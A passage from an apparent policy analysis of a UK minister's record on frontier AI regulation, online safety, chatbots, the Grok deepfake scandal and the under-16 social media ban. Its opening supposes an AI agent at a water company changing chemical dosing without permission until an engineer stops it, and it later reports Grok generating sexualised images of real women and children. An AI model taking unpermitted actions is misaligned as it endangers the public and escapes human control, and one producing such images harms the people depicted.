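Two weeks later, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The closest his October plan came to proposing legislation was the idea of amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as health, energy and drinking water.

Narayan was considering, among other changes, a way to identify and report near misses. Suppose an AI agent at a water company tries to change the chemical dosing without permission and an engineer stops it in time. Nobody has been harmed, so the company might prefer to keep quiet. If it had to report what happened, officials could warn other companies that use the same agent. The aviation industry has learned a great deal from such reports.

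Amending a bill already before Parliament would also be much quicker than starting a new one. But Narayan wrote about consulting "the operators who would need to deliver" the changes, which suggests the duties would fall mainly on hospitals and water companies. The Hugging Face incident began inside a developer's test, so a reporting rule for operators of essential services would probably not have covered it.

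Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began hearings on AI security on 13 October, the day after Narayan published his plan. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded, and AISI and senior officials appeared last. The committee said in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that it would judge the cyber bill's protections against the evidence.

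### Ten gaps

The committee published its conclusions, *Guardrails for growth*, on 18 November. Seven of its eleven members are Labour MPs, so Narayan could not easily dismiss the committee as an opponent of the government.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's controls on frontier AI. Britain has not defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk it will tolerate. AISI has no legal right to examine a model. Developers' safety claims lack independent verification, and there are too few controls on how companies train and use models internally. Developers do not have to provide evidence of safety before release and have no general duty to report incidents. The state lacks adequate power to restrict or halt a model. The committee also wanted stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, better remedies for people harmed by AI, and more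 protection for whistleblowers.

Narayan's October statement touched on access, verification and the reporting of incidents, but contained no proposals on the other seven gaps.

Some of the gaps would be hard for any minister to close. A law has to define how much danger is too much, and *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. But Parliament could protect whistleblowers or require companies to report accidents without settling that disagreement.

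The committee's main recommendations combine five approaches: targeted laws against known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It also asked the government for a strategy explaining how old and new laws would fit together. This resembles the analysis Onwurah was asking for in February.

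The committee's most direct answer to Narayan's position is that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The committee also used his own argument about growth. It calculated from international estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to the economy, but only if people trust it enough to use it. Narayan had told MPs and peers in February that Britain would benefit only "if people adopt it with trust".

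### Are the arguments against a law any good?

Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary and one of Narayan's two senior ministers, rejected a frontier AI law on the BBC on 6 December. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release, even though the head of MI6 had just called for such testing to become the norm. His main worry was that Britain might legislate and, "as a result of that", lose access to the best models (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*).

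Officials have reason to fear that a new regulator could cost AISI its early access to American systems. AISI recently found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours, and the government would have less time to prepare if it learned of such abilities only after release. Britain is also a much smaller market than the United States, so a company might decide that launching there was not worth the trouble.

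Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Companies want British customers, and the European Union, though a far bigger market, has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. Britain's voluntary approach has not secured its access to models either. MPs cited recent American restrictions on models, including Anthropic's, as evidence that relying on allies is dangerous, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*.

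Reynolds's argument is therefore strongest against a law that would let Britain delay a launch or force a company to hand over its model. It is much weaker against the other measures on the committee's list. For example, better protection for employees in London who report a danger would give a company little reason to withhold a product from British customers.

Narayan has not publicly made Reynolds's argument that a law would put AISI's voluntary access at risk. He may well agree with it, since he praised that access in February and worked to keep it in the autumn.

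He has argued that Britain cannot deal with the problem alone, in his October speech and, less carefully, in his claim about superintelligence. Reynolds, in Constantin's report, went further and said that no single country could pass such a law. The committee accepts part of this, since most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and beyond British jurisdiction. An agent running on a server in California can attack a British hospital whatever Parliament does. But that is a reason to seek a treaty as well as a law. Britain will also find it harder to persuade the G20 to accept rules in 2027 if it has declined to adopt any of them at home.

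The argument most clearly Narayan's own is that existing law, enforced where people use AI, is enough for nearly everything. He is probably right about most everyday uses, where regulators know their sectors and can usually correct mistakes. For frontier models, it is the weakest of the arguments, because the regulators cannot block a release and much of the danger arises before anyone outside the company has used the system. Narayan partly conceded this in October when he said the government could not rely solely on developers to assess and manage their own risks.

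He could not have passed a law by himself in either job, but nothing he has said publicly suggests that he asked for a frontier AI bill and was turned down.

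## What did he do about chatbots, Grok's deepfakes and children online?

Online safety is the part of Narayan's old brief where the government did pass new laws on AI. In his October 2026 speech at Imperial College, he said he was proud to be "the minister who banned" the use of AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and to have announced a social media ban for under-16s. Most of those decisions were Liz Kendall's or were made before either of them took office. Narayan mostly took regulations through Parliament and defended the law to MPs, and he was slow to accept that it had a gap on chatbots.

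### How the Online Safety Act works

The Online Safety Act 2023 covers search engines, pornography sites, and services where users see each other's content, such as X. Companies must assess how likely their service is to expose people to illegal content, reduce that risk, and take illegal content down quickly once they know about it. Services that children are likely to use must also protect children from harmful content, including pornography.

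The Act is stricter about a list of "priority offences", such as sharing intimate images without consent. Companies must look for this content without waiting for complaints, and try to stop users from ever seeing it.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces these rules. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). In the most serious cases it can ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it. But Ofcom judges a company's systems and does not rule on individual posts, so a vile image staying online does not by itself prove that anyone has broken the Act.

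Narayan's first job under the Online Safety Act was to add two offences to its priority list: encouraging serious self-harm and cyberflashing (sending someone an unwanted sexual image). The government announced the self-harm change on 8 September 2025, his second day as a minister, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Government announced amendment to Online Safety Act 2023*. Officials had presumably started work on it under Peter Kyle. Narayan laid the regulations in October and took them through committee on 18 November, and they came into force on 8 January 2026. He told the committee that about 450,000 people aged 18 to 24 had seen content encouraging self-harm. He also said the new duties would take full effect only when Ofcom updated its codes of practice.

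The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats supported the change, though the Conservative spokesman, Ben Spencer, wondered why it had taken so long. Narayan later credited Kendall with the self-harm decision.

### Which chatbots does the Act cover?

The Act covers a chatbot if it lets users share content with each other or searches the live web for its answers. A company whose chatbot does neither may have no duty under the Act, even if the chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm.

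Spencer raised this at the November committee and complained that the government seemed "all over the place". Narayan replied that there was "no lack of clarity" because every provider could tell whether it was in scope, according to Hansard's *Draft Online Safety Act 2023 (Priority Offences) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025). He was right that the boundary was clear, but Spencer wanted to know whether it was in the right place. Narayan said the open question was whether the chatbots outside the Act posed a particular risk, and that Kendall had commissioned work on it.

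In a Westminster Hall debate on 10 December, Narayan invited MPs to write to him if they knew of "exceptions or spaces" in the Act that created a risk. Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat spokeswoman, had described one to him three weeks earlier, when she asked who was accountable if a one-to-one chatbot produced self-harm content.

Kendall told the Commons on 12 January 2026 that her officials had found gaps and she wanted to close them, by legislation if necessary. Six weeks later, Narayan was more guarded, telling the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the Act already covered most of the risk from chatbots but that there was "a theoretical possibility" of gaps. Lord Alton, the chair, replied that people had asked AI how to kill themselves and that one young person had then done so. Narayan called this "absolutely horrific" and said that meeting bereaved families had made him want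 to move fast, though their cases had involved the internet more generally.

Ministers asked Parliament for what Narayan called "permissive powers", which would allow but not oblige them to extend the Act to more chatbots later. On 18 March the House of Lords voted for a tougher measure, which would make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred to have Ofcom regulate the companies.

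The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which included the power, became law on 29 April. Lawyers' accounts differ on what became of the Lords' proposal. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists a criminal offence for chatbots that generate prohibited content, while the summary in Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* mentions only offences for tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

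The power did not by itself bring any chatbot under the Online Safety Act, because ministers still had to make regulations. After the Act containing the power passed, Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* described these regulations as expected. It is unclear whether ministers have made any since. When Narayan assured the human rights committee in February that his department had acted on the gap, the department had only requested the power to do so.

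### Grok

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress real women and children in photographs or put them in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported estimates that Grok shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, reported "criminal imagery" of girls as young as 11.

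Narayan said in a written answer about Grok's deepfakes on 7 January that there were "no excuses not to act" and that Ofcom was looking into the matter urgently (Narayan, *X Corp*, 2026). That week X restricted image creation to paying subscribers. Kendall told the Commons on 12 January that this was "monetising abuse" (Hansard, *Social Media*, 2026).

Ofcom had opened a formal investigation into X that morning. Kendall also announced that an offence of creating or requesting intimate images without consent would come into force within the week, and that she would add it to the priority list. Parliament had passed the offence in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but the government had not brought it into force when the scandal broke. She promised a ban on "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes.

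X gave way within days and said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Ofcom called this "a welcome development", according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, but continued its investigation.

The gap in the Act then restricted Ofcom's investigation. On 3 February Ofcom said that the investigation did not include xAI and that the law limited what it could do about illegal images made by standalone chatbots, as MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026) reported. It could examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of such images spreading on its network, but it had much less power over xAI, which built the tool. MPs had raised a similar problem with Narayan in November.

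Kendall had said the investigation "must not take months and months". Ofcom spent part of February and March testing X and Grok with its own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert. On 14 October, nine months after opening the investigation, Ofcom narrowed it to illegal content. It had found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, but X had fixed this fault, which had little to do with Grok. Ofcom had not reached even a provisional decision, and promised another update before the end of the year.

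In the January debate, the Conservatives said laws against much of this already existed and the government had voted down tougher amendments from Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer. The Liberal Democrats complained that Ofcom had taken more than a week to open an investigation and lacked the resources to take on giant companies. Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, asked whether Ofcom had "the stomach" for the fight. Kendall called the case a test and said people wanted to see action.

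Narayan replied to similar doubts in April, saying that Ofcom's budget had grown significantly, that nobody had told him it was short of capacity, and that the system was still very new. Two months later Kendall asked Ofcom's new chair for an urgent review of its ability to enforce the law, which suggests she did not think enforcement was working well.

In the October speech, Narayan said he and the Secretary of State had stood up to "the richest man in the world" and had Britain's position "upheld in practice". X changed Grok while British ministers were threatening the company, and the ministers deserve some credit. But other countries were also acting against X, some by blocking it, so it's hard to say how much difference Britain made. When Narayan spoke, it was still undecided whether X had broken British law.

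### Banning the tools

The Crime and Policing Act also contains the ban on nudification tools, which makes it an offence for companies or individuals to supply tools designed to make intimate images of people without their consent. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a report and stop anyone from uploading them again. Managers can be personally liable if their company fails to comply.

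The same Act makes it an offence to make or supply AI models optimised to produce child sexual abuse material. In December 2025, Narayan presented this as an example of the government acting on "disgusting" harm. The offence was already in the Crime and Policing Bill when the Home Office introduced it on 25 February 2025, more than six months before he or Kendall joined the technology department.

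He had a better claim to credit for a related change in November 2025. Creating child abuse images is a crime even for someone checking whether a model can produce them, so developers and charities could not test models without risking prosecution. The government amended the bill to let approved experts, including the Internet Watch Foundation, run these tests before a model's release. Narayan told MPs he was "very proud" of the amendment. It makes prevention possible but does not require developers to give testers access.

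Narayan usually prefers to regulate how people use AI, but these offences punish the supply of the tool itself. They are also narrow. Someone selling an app called a "clothes remover" would be easy to prosecute, but Grok is a general-purpose chatbot, and xAI could argue that it never designed Grok to undress anyone. The ban might therefore not have covered the product that caused the scandal. Ofcom would then have to rely on a platform's duties under the Online Safety Act, or ministers would have to use their new power over chatbots.

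In September 2026, Ofcom was still setting out what platforms should do, and it warned them that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against intimate images and deepfakes.

### Iranian bots and Scottish nationalists

Narayan's responsibilities also included disinformation. On 14 April 2026 he gave evidence to the Foreign Affairs Committee on foreign attempts to undermine British democracy (*Disinformation diplomacy*, 2026). Emily Thornberry, the chair, described 1,300 fake accounts, run from Iran, that posed as Scottish nationalists and fell silent whenever Iran's internet went down. Two other ministers had told her that Narayan's department should deal with the accounts, and she wanted to know who was responsible.

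Narayan said that Ofcom was responsible for enforcing the law, and that he was the junior minister for it and Kendall the senior one. He thought there was a significant case that the accounts amounted to foreign interference, which is a priority offence. Platforms needed only reasonable grounds to infer it, which he called a "low bar". Thornberry then read out a letter in which Ofcom's chief executive had called the offence "a high bar".

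She asked for one example of a platform removing foreign interference because of the Act. Narayan had none, though his official, Talitha Rowland, said platforms did take such material down and published some of what they found. He pointed out the relevant duties were less than a year old and offered to ask the companies for data.

He agreed with the committee about the danger, calling such campaigns one of the most severe threats to the country, and said, "I do not feel satisfied with the scale of response we have." But he was unenthusiastic about creating a national centre for countering disinformation, though MPs said similar centres had worked in France, Sweden and Ukraine. He said that as a former civil servant he had seen enough reorganisations to doubt that they solve much.

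Narayan wanted to give users more control over the algorithms that choose what they see, and give researchers better access to platforms' data. He said that from 2027 people could opt out of anonymous content on the main platforms. He also hoped to consult that summer on protecting people from "digital replicas", AI-made copies of their face or voice. Most of these measures avoid making ministers the judges of what is true, which is sensible in a democracy. But they would do little for people who never change the default settings, probably the majority.

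### The under-16 ban

Pressure for a social media age limit had been growing for months. In the Grok debate, the Conservatives had called for a minimum age of 16 and pointed out that Andy Burnham, then mayor of Greater Manchester, agreed. The government consulted from March to May 2026 and received more than 116,000 responses. Nine in ten parents supported a ban.

Starmer and Kendall announced the ban on 15 June in DSIT's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026). They planned to copy Australia's model, which covers sites such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube but not messaging services like WhatsApp. They also promised to limit livestreaming and strangers' contact with children, including in games, and to set a minimum age of 18 for "romantic companion" chatbots, which simulate a sexual relationship with the user.

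The ban is not yet in force. The government laid the first regulations before Parliament on 8 December, and platforms will have to keep under-16s out from 26 May 2027, according to *Childhood first* (2026), a press release from the culture department (DCMS). Ministers expect the ban to cover Reddit, Discord and Pinterest as well as the larger networks, and Ofcom will publish the full list in May. The rules on livestreaming and strangers need further regulations, which the government has promised by the same month. Ofcom will get an extra £20 million next year, paid for by industry fees.

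### Was he "the minister who banned" it?

Narayan helped to ban the creation of intimate images without consent, but he did not do it alone, and the most important step came before he was a minister. Parliament made this a crime in the 2025 Act, when Kyle ran the department. Kendall announced that the offence would come into force and that the government would ban nudification tools, and Narayan repeated both promises in written answers over the following weeks. He also helped with the Crime and Policing Bill and told Thornberry that he was dealing with its changes to the Online Safety Act, but it was a Home Office bill.

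His claim about the under-16 ban is weaker. He told his audience that he was the minister "announcing" it, but the announcement went out in the names of Starmer, Kendall and their department. Kendall listed the ban among her three proudest achievements at the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) hearing in July. Dods Political Intelligence credits Narayan with contributing to the consultation, including by studying Australia's approach. He may have done more than the public record shows, since junior ministers often do a lot of work that their boss announces.

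Online safety had left Narayan's portfolio in July, and in the same speech he said he was working "hand in glove" with Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary. She took over the unfinished work on chatbots and the under-16 ban, and she and Burnham announced the regulations in December.
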